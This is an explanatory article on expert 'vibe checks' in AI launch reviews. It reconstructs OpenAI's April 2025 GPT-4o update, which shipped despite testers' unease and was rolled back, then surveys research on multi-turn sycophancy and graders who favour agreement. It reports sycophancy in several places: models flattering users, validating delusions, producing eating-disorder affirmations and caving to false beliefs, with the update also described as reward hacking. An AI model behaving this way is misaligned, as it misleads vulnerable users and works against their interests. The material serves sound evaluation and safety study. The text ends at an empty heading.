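# Expert vibe checks and qualitative red flags in AI model launch reviews

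## What a vibe check is and where it falls in a launch review

In a vibe check, people use an AI model and then judge how it behaves, without following a fixed scoring rule. Chatbot companies run these checks before they release a new model or a new version of an existing one. The check is one part of the launch review, in which a company looks at all its evidence on a model and decides whether to release it. Much of that evidence compares the candidate, which is the version under review, with the baseline, which is the version the public is using at the time.

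In a vibe check, testers give remarks, while the rest of the review mostly produces numbers. Occasionally a remark is a red flag, meaning a tester's report that something seems wrong before anyone has measured it. Some red flags are as vague as "It feels off."

### How a company updates a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The company trains it further to turn it into a product, and trains again for each update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly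 rated ones less likely.

The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behavior. But nobody writes that behavior down line by line, so somebody has to try an update to learn what it is like.

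Updates of this kind are frequent. GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, and in the year after its launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update included many small adjustments. Engineers test the adjustments separately, then combine them into one model, which goes to the launch review.

### The review steps at OpenAI in May 2025

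OpenAI published its list of review steps on May 2, 2025, days after it began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that it had shipped despite some testers' doubts. The list has four main entries.

Offline evaluations run the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, with no live users. OpenAI's sets cover math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The proxy is limited because a fixed set includes only situations that someone thought to test.

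OpenAI informally calls expert testing "vibe checks". Before each launch, internal experts spend a good deal of time with the new model, looking for problems that automated tests and user experiments might miss. OpenAI describes these experts as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. They judge whether the model's responses feel helpful and respectful and whether they fit the Spec's values, and OpenAI acknowledges that these judgments partly depend on taste.

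Safety evaluations check whether the candidate meets a safety bar. At OpenAI, most of the evaluations that could block a launch dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had some tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. Potential frontier models got an extra check for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Frontier models and models with risky new product features also went through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model. A routine update to a chatbot's personality would not obviously qualify for the severe-risk check or for red teaming.

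OpenAI runs small A/B tests last, after the safety checks have run and once it thinks the candidate may be an improvement. An A/B test gives the candidate to some randomly chosen users and the baseline to others. OpenAI then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These aggregate measures can show that people liked the candidate better, but very little about why.

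Of the four, only the safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result would stop the release until someone resolved it. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's account, that signals about general behavior and personality, which vibe checks are meant to catch, did not block launches at the time. Good offline scores and a good A/B test counted in a candidate's favor, but the people deciding on the launch chose how much weight to give a tester's unease.

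OpenAI's account identifies the people who weighed the evidence and made the decision only as "we", without naming a role or a committee. It also doesn't say who saw which results. Anyone with access can look up a score and compare it with the baseline's, but an impression reaches the decision-makers only if the tester describes it well enough and somebody passes it on.

OpenAI has since added a step, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that replays recent conversations. Software removes the old model's reply, the candidate model writes a new one, and automated graders count undesired behavior. Across several releases, using about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, the typical forecast differed by a factor of 1.5 from the rate OpenAI later measured in real use. Because the prompts come from real users, the method avoids part of the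 problem with fixed prompt sets. It still leaves plenty for human testers to do, since it regenerates a single reply, while a tester can carry on a conversation for an hour. In the published work, OpenAI also counted 20 known categories of bad behavior and searched beyond them only for new kinds of misalignment, so a slightly overeager tone would turn up only if someone had thought to look for it.

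### Who does the testing

Several groups of people try out a model around its launch, and the names for them are easy to mix up.

An expert tester is someone who tries a candidate model before launch and has long experience with the company's models and how they are meant to behave. OpenAI's model designers are the clearest example.

Dogfooding is the habit of employees using their own company's product in daily work, before or alongside the public. Dogfooders may have no special knowledge of model behavior, but they have real work to do and therefore some idea of whether the model helped. A recent case comes from Google, which unveiled its Gemini 4 model on September 30, 2026. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, relays a Bloomberg report that employees had found the model's real-world performance did not always match its scores on benchmarks,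 the standard tests that many companies report. But employees disagreed. 鲍, in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, writes that some complained about coding and one singled out the design of websites and apps. Another employee described a broad consensus inside the company that the model was at the frontier, and denied that it had trouble with real coding tasks. Google called the criticism inaccurate. These accounts don't settle who was right, but they show that dogfooding tends to give a reviewer a range of opinions from people doing different jobs.

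A trusted tester is an outsider who gets early access to an unreleased model or feature in return for feedback. Google recruits trusted testers for its Gemini app. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, the company wants "power users" and asks applicants about their profession, how often they use AI tools and what experience they have with rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. Google Labs, which runs the company's experimental products, has a similar sign-up form on which applicants agree to give honest and constructive feedback.

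Any of these people can do a vibe check, which is different from red teaming even when the same person does both in one week. A red teamer acts as an adversary, looking for the worst the model can be made to do, and succeeds by extracting something harmful. Someone doing a vibe check wants to know what the model is like in ordinary use. A chatbot can refuse every attempt to get a bomb recipe and still flatter everyone who shows it a poem.

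OpenAI also invites outside subject-matter experts to try its models on real tasks from their fields and give structured input. This superficially resembles a vibe check, but the experts mainly assess what the model can do. A virologist, for instance, can assess its abilities in biology without having a view on whether it is pleasant, pushy or too quick to agree.

### A candidate that wins on every number

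In an invented example, a company's candidate model beats the baseline on every measure. It scores two points higher in math and three points higher in coding, and it passes the safety evaluations. In the A/B test, it gets more thumbs-ups, and users who compare two answers side by side pick the candidate's 54% of the time.

An expert tester spends an afternoon with the candidate model. She tells it she is about to lend most of her savings to her brother-in-law's restaurant and asks for a repayment schedule. When she gave the baseline the same request, it supplied the schedule and asked whether the loan was in writing. The candidate's schedule is just as correct and better laid out, but the candidate praises her generosity and doesn't ask about a written agreement. She tries a dozen other things, and none of the answers is wrong. At the end of the day she writes, "Good answers. Somehow I trust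 it less than the old one."

The tester may have found a real problem even if all the numbers in this story are accurate. A math score doesn't measure how well a model answers a question about family loans. The safety evaluations test whether the model helps with serious harm, and users may well press thumbs-up because a reply complimented them. The tester may have noticed early signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Or she may simply miss the baseline after using it for a year. One friendly sentence is weak evidence, and another tester might have liked it. Her note doesn't contain enough to show which explanation is right.

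### How common the practice is

Many people outside AI companies also judge models this way. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, 14% were unsure, and 4% (two people) said they had not. In the same survey, 86% said a model had at some point felt significantly better or worse than its reported scores suggested.

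The survey defined vibe-testing as any informal evaluation with one's own prompts or tasks, conscious or unconscious, and it is hard to see how a daily chatbot user could honestly answer no to that. The 86% covers only those who answered the question. The published percentages fit 44 people, 38 of whom said yes, so if the seven who didn't answer had all said no, the share would drop to about three in four. The question also covered all past use, so a single surprising model in several years was enough for a yes. Respondents' ratings of how closely their impressions match published benchmark results are probably more informative. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely), half of those who answered chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1 or 7. These users seem to find benchmarks roughly right most of the time, with some exceptions.

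To test a model, 73% try tasks from their own work and 65% compare the outputs of different models. About half check tone, style or personality. Half improvise their prompts, and only one in ten keeps a consistent set. When they judge a response, 92% count correctness among the things that matter most, while 33% count tone or style. Itzhak and colleagues sort these habits into dimensions of what people test and how they judge it. This emphasis on correctness differs from a company's vibe check, where other tests already cover much of correctness and the tester largely checks what those tests don't cover.

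A sample like this can show that the practice is common among heavy technical users and roughly what they do, but it can't give a rate for chatbot users in general. Itzhak and colleagues recruited unpaid respondents through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Of those respondents, 94% described themselves as technical or as AI experts, and 92% used AI tools every day. The survey was titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems", which must have appealed most to people who already do it. Even if the 51 respondents had been a random sample, the 82% figure would only place the true rate between about 70% and 90%, and self-selection is a bigger problem than that uncertainty.

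Also, no one checked whether the models that felt worse than their scores were actually worse, which is the more serious gap for a launch review. Someone picking a chatbot for their own use can go by feel and lose little if they are wrong, but an expert tester is judging for everyone who will get the update, many of whom want different things from it.

### What a reviewer has to decide

The reviewer at the invented company now has a page of good scores and a note from one tester who is uneasy about the model. The note's value depends partly on decisions made weeks earlier about whom to ask, how to run the sessions and how to record what testers say. The choice of testers matters because a model designer, an office dogfooder and an outside enthusiast will notice different things. The reviewer has to judge how far to trust one expert's impression and, if it deserves any trust, try to turn it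 into an evaluation that other people can repeat. Often there won't be time, and the reviewer must then weigh an unmeasured doubt against metrics that all look fine. The tester has to decide whom to tell if the reviewer dismisses the concern. The company also has to decide, preferably well before launch week, whether a tester's judgment can stop a release.

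## How the April 2025 GPT-4o update shipped despite testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that had done well in the company's tests, even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Three days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI started withdrawing it. The company published accounts of the episode on April 29 and May 2. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

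### From many candidates to HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and vaguer things like intuition. They were also working on memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI picked the handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them with some users. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

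By April 2025, the return rate, the share of users who came back daily or weekly, had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, though it had not always been one. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and became head of ChatGPT that year, had worked on consumer products at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

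OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure on the grounds that people return to a product they find useful. But a chatbot can also bring people back by flattering them. OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use wasn't always a good sign. In its monthlong study of 981 people, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may chat more, so the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it makes a rising return rate harder to interpret as purely good news.

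### What the testers said about HH

HH also went through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI and the Times agree that testers had doubts but describe the doubts differently.

| | OpenAI, May 2, 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts | Some expert testers | The Model Behavior team |
| What bothered them | The model "felt" slightly off; some worried more about its changed tone and style | HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language |
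| Whether they raised sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | The team opened a Slack channel to discuss it |
| Basis | The company's own review, days after the rollback | One team member on HH feeling off; three employees on the channel |

Both versions could be true. OpenAI's denial covers only what testers flagged as part of hands-on testing, and a Slack conversation might not count. Flattery is also partly a matter of tone, so if a tester complained that HH gushed, a colleague could have recorded that as a complaint about style.

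The update's purpose may have made complaints about a change in tone easier to dismiss. In its April 29 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had been trying to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive, so a tester who reported a change in tone was partly describing an intended effect.

Still, it would be odd if no tester had thought of the word "sycophancy". The testers knew the Model Spec well, which explicitly tells models not to be sycophantic, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out.

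Both sources have weaknesses. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake to its customers, and the launch looks more excusable if nobody had named the problem. The Times's sources spoke months after the public had settled on "sycophantic" as the word for HH, so they could easily have remembered a vague unease as something more specific. The best evidence that somebody at OpenAI had identified the fault is the Slack channel, because three people told the Times about it and a channel is harder to misremember than a feeling. The Times doesn't say when the channel opened, but in its story the channel comes before the decision to launch.

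If OpenAI's version is complete, the testers noticed something and couldn't say what it was. In that case the review failed during testing, and more time or better questions might have helped the testers identify the problem as flattery. The Times's version implies a later failure. Its sources describe the fault specifically enough that someone could have checked it in an afternoon by showing HH and the existing model the same mediocre business plans and comparing the praise. Either nobody did this, or the decision-makers gave the result too little weight. The testers may also have discussed sycophancy among themselves while the decision-makers heard only that the model felt off.

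Georgetown Law takes the harsh view that OpenAI released the update despite issues it had recognized. OpenAI's own post supports this only if "issues" includes testers' vague unease, because it doesn't show that anyone had specifically identified sycophancy.

### The decision to launch

The people deciding whether to release HH had offline evaluations that generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and A/B results suggesting that users liked the model, but the testers had raised doubts. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, but that work was not yet part of launch reviews. Some experts told the Times they found the lack of a sycophancy test astounding, since Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had developed one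 in 2022.

OpenAI had other warnings. It says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails had alerted the company to behavior it hadn't seen before. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had little idea how common such cases were. Neither OpenAI nor the Times says whether anyone raised the emails during HH's review.

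OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The Times also reports that performance metrics outweighed the vibe check. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong and promised that testers' doubts can block a launch.

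Framing the choice as releasing HH or releasing nothing left out other options. HH was one of a handful of finalists, all with high scores on intelligence and safety. OpenAI could in principle have released a runner-up, or held HH for another week while somebody looked into the complaint. It is not publicly known whether anyone suggested either option.

It is also unclear who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and how large HH's lead was in the A/B test. It would be especially useful to know what the testers thought of the other finalists. If only HH felt off, the cause was probably something specific to how it was trained, and a runner-up might have been fine. A problem with all the finalists would more likely have come from something they shared, such as training data or the model they started from.

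### Four days in public

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality." The company said little else because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. In *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, the technology site BGR asked how OpenAI had improved the model and why.

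Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

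The Times attributes the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have spoken for everyone else. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of those who got HH may have liked it, as the users in the A/B test had. The test may have been right about what users preferred, even though the complaints show that some of what they preferred was bad for them, or at least embarrassing for OpenAI.

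OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's messages. Changing the prompt is quick because it doesn't require retraining, but the model keeps the tendencies it learned in training. OpenAI said the change reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

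The same day, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley recalled thinking. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would hopefully follow later that day.

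### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to bring in fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

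A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shows the model a weak poem, and training compares a frank answer with a gushing one. The primary signal rates the frank answer 0.8 and the gushing one 0.6. The signal from user ratings leans the other way, with 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the gushing one. If *w* is the share of the total reward that comes from user ratings, the totals are:

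- Frank answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*
- Gushing answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.8 × *w*

When user ratings make up 10% of the reward, the frank answer scores 0.77 and the gushing answer 0.62, so training makes frankness more likely. The two answers tie when the share is 40%. At 50%, the gushing answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65 and training pushes the model toward flattery, even though each signal still gives both answers the same scores as before.

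With the same numbers, changes that pass individually can still fail when combined. Suppose two teams each add a signal that favors agreeable answers, and each signal makes up a quarter of the total reward. The frank answer still scores higher with either signal alone, but with both, the agreeable signals make up half the reward and the gushing answer scores higher. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its training uses more signals. Some of the changes in HH, such as those to memory, may also have worked in another way. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

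Georgetown Law calls the result reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in its feedback to gain approval. The label fits only loosely, because OpenAI had chosen to reward answers that users liked and says its mistake was that it gave their approval too much weight. That choice also complicated the review, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the A/B test.

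On April 29, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On May 2 it offered an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The Times was more definite, reporting that the teams examined HH's ingredients and traced the problem to too much weight on conversations that users had liked. These explanations are consistent and plausible. But neither of OpenAI's posts describes an experiment in which engineers retrained HH without the new signal and checked whether the flattery went away, so it is hard to say how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings and how much from everything else.

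### The restored version had the same fault

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored the version it had released in late March, known internally as GG, and described it as having more balanced behavior. But Altman wrote that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of them were very good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates include GG.

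OpenAI could have gone back to an older version. According to the Times, it didn't want to lose the gains in math, science and coding that had come with GG. That was part of why it kept the model, even though its chief executive considered it too flattering. The decision is easier to defend than the release of HH, since GG was familiar and an older model would have given many users worse answers. But it left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem.

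GG's tendency to flatter users also affects what can be learned from the HH review. As the version in public use, GG was presumably the baseline in the A/B test, so users who preferred HH were choosing between two models that flattered them. The testers may have had a similar difficulty. Someone who had used GG for weeks would mainly notice how HH differed from it, and that difference may have felt small even if both models were far from meeting the Model Spec. Testers who called HH "slightly off" could have described the difference accurately and still understated the problem.

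The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. HH can't explain most of this pattern, because the public had it for less than a week and some of the conversations went on for months. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which the Times describes as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking.

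### Lawsuits and the 42-state subpoena

Several lawsuits now mention the April update, but they have produced no court findings on it. Some of their allegations fit poorly with the dates when HH was in use.

Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the update made GPT-4o even more sycophantic. The plaintiff is the mother of a 24-year-old web developer who died by suicide in July 2025. As an example of the increased sycophancy, the complaint cites a conversation in which ChatGPT took the daughter's side in a family quarrel about which it had almost no information. That conversation took place on April 21, three days before the rollout began, so the daughter was using an earlier version unless she was in the A/B test. She died two months after the rollback, and the complaint says that OpenAI made further updates in between.

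In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Jacob Lee Irwin alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He later spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that the April update was noticeably more sycophantic, but argue that the "purported rollback" didn't reverse what was happening to him. The most intense exchanges they describe, 1,460 messages in 48 hours, date from late May, well after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

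The exchanges in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) predate the April update, and the earliest, from March 1, 2025, also predates GG. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus Christ in the weeks before he attempted suicide in late March. If the quoted conversations are accurate, the three complaints give some reason to doubt that HH was an isolated accident, but they provide much less evidence about how HH itself behaved.

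The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed sycophancy as a feature to draw users into deeper conversations. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is good evidence of how the model behaved, but it doesn't show that OpenAI intended that behavior.

The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint describes staff objections to the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for that launch into a week. Its factual allegations don't mention HH or the testers who doubted it, which is surprising, since a launch against testers' advice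 would seem to help the state's case.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for younger users.

A wider inquiry began on June 12, 2026, when 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, which demands documents but doesn't accuse the company of anything. The topics include "model sycophancy", advertising, user retention and the handling of health data, according to a report by The Wall Street Journal, which had seen the subpoena, relayed by Bernama (2026). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is leading the inquiry, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*.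 OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

No internal document about HH appears to have become public. The lawsuits quote OpenAI's public statements when they discuss the April update. The dated messages in the Slack channel would show whether the testers had named sycophancy before the launch, and the attorneys general may be able to request them.

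## Why changes in tone and sycophancy pass tests but show in long use

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it reviewed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But a company that has one can still miss a change in a model's manner, because most tests are short and many graders like agreeable answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured several of these problems, some of which also affect human testers.

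### Single questions and long conversations

In a typical test, the model answers one message, and a person or a program scores the answer. Such tests are cheap to run and resemble a lot of ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that users average only 2.5 turns (a turn is one message and its reply) in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot conversations. But a user who dislikes an answer can repeat their claim, get upset or mention their job title, and a one-message test ends before any of that happens.

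*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how models respond when a user keeps arguing for a false belief. A language model played the user, who never gave up the belief and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. In 100 of the conversations with each tested model, the belief was a factual error, such as the idea that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The tested model "collapsed" when it stated the error as true in its own voice.

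| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

The figures include a few questions (two to eight per model) on which the model never gave the right answer in the first place. The models resisted better in another 100 conversations, where the false belief was a stereotype. GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed in the first five turns of these, so it would have scored perfectly on a five-turn test, but by turn 25 it had collapsed in 20% of them.

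These rates can only go up, since a conversation counts as collapsed from the first failure onward. The increase could mean that repeated pressure makes a model more likely to give in, or just that more turns give it more chances to fail. GPT-5.6 Terra's results on the factual questions look more like the second. It gave in on 25 of 100 questions in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five (27%), and then 8 of the remaining 55 (15%), and the rate stayed below 20% after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the first explanation better, because it gave in on 51 questions in the first five turns and 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five. By turn 10, each of the four models already had at least two-thirds of the failures it would have by turn 25, so a tester can learn most of this without running all 25 turns.

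Arguing with a model exposes more sycophancy when the user responds to what the model says. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Human testers adapt their arguments without being told to, which is a point in favor of hands-on testing.

Few real users are this stubborn, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday failures. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler pressure in 500 scenarios about work, family, health and similar subjects. Each conversation had five messages from a simulated user and five replies. On the scenarios aimed at sycophancy, the failure rates of eight current models ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are probably inflated, because the researchers built each scenario twice and kept the version on which one of the eight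 models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed.

In the same study, 94% of the failures came after the first reply. An even spread would already put 80% there, because four of the five replies come after the first, and some of the pressure in the scenarios also comes later. Still, a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

In medical conversations, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 6.99% of multi-turn responses and 2.53% of single-turn ones. The gap varied by model, and GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both settings.

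### Anthropic's two suicide and self-harm tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is the company's public report on how it tested the model, which it released only to partner organizations. It shows a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model included for comparison. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.41% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it responded appropriately throughout only 64% of longer conversations on those subjects.

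The 35-point gap can't be attributed to conversation length, because the two tests also differ in material and grading. For the longer conversations, Anthropic had introduced new graders that check for problems such as late referrals to crisis services and language that supports a user's reluctance to seek help. The longer test is also small. Its margin of error is 14 points, which implies about 45 conversations if that is a standard 95% margin.

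Part of the gap is also arithmetic, because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. If each reply failed independently 0.59% of the time, about 6% of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure. To reach 36%, about 4.4% of replies would have to fail. Counting whole conversations therefore explains little of the gap, and the rest could come from harder material, stricter grading or a model that gets worse as the conversation goes on.

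It is better to compare different models on the same test. On single messages, Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 99.41%, 99.48% and 99.58%, and the differences were within the margin of error. On longer conversations they scored 64%, 76% and 94%, and the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was statistically significant. A reviewer who saw only the single-message scores would have thought the three models equally good.

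### Acceptable replies that form a bad pattern

Suppose a company's current model opens one reply in ten with a compliment and the candidate opens four in ten that way. A grader who checks whether each reply is acceptable will pass almost all of them, because a compliment is rarely a fault. A tester who reads one reply can't tell the models apart either. But a tester who reads 30 replies from the candidate will see about 12 compliments, compared with about 3 from the current model, and may start to find the candidate cloying without knowing why. A program could catch this by counting compliments, but only if somebody thought to write one.

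Timing matters as well as quantity. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations of 20 turns. The researchers wrote only the first user message in each conversation. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the rest, playing a trusting person who was exploring conspiracy theories, sliding into mania or developing a grand theory. The team ran 14 such scenarios with both models, once through the ChatGPT website and once through the API, the interface for software developers, for 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four kinds of good behavior and four kinds of bad.

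On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equally prone to reinforce delusions and escalate the drama in the first few turns, but GPT-4o became much worse than GPT-5 in the second half of the conversations. Over whole conversations, GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was about three times GPT-5's, and a short test would have missed most of that difference.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help at nearly the same overall rate. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end. This difference doesn't show up in an average, and it matters a good deal if the user is getting worse.

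In one conversation with GPT-5, after repeated advice to get help, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at the hospital, apparently while still typing. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. Each reply is kind and reasonable, so a grader who saw only one would have little to object to, but the conversation as a whole is strange.

### Graders who prefer agreement

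A model can also score well because its graders like the fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

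Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the two experiments that compared chatbot replies directly, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. After the live chats, people who used the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Users asked to rate the model at the end of such a chat would therefore favor the one that gave worse advice.

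The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, but few candidates differ from the baseline that much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the kind of data companies collect, in which people choose between two or more answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable 51.8% of the time. When the answers differed in agreeableness, voters therefore picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, that share was only about 52%.

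Much of the preference was also harmless, because people often favored agreement when the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This is decent evidence that people don't simply love flattery, and it suggests that the choice of graders and instructions matters a lot. Still, a candidate model could win an A/B test by a few points just by flattering users a little more.

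Replacing people with an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, doesn't automatically solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that could lead a judge to reward agreement, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring rules that either emphasized or suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the rules that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement. Randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

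### Memory and personal context

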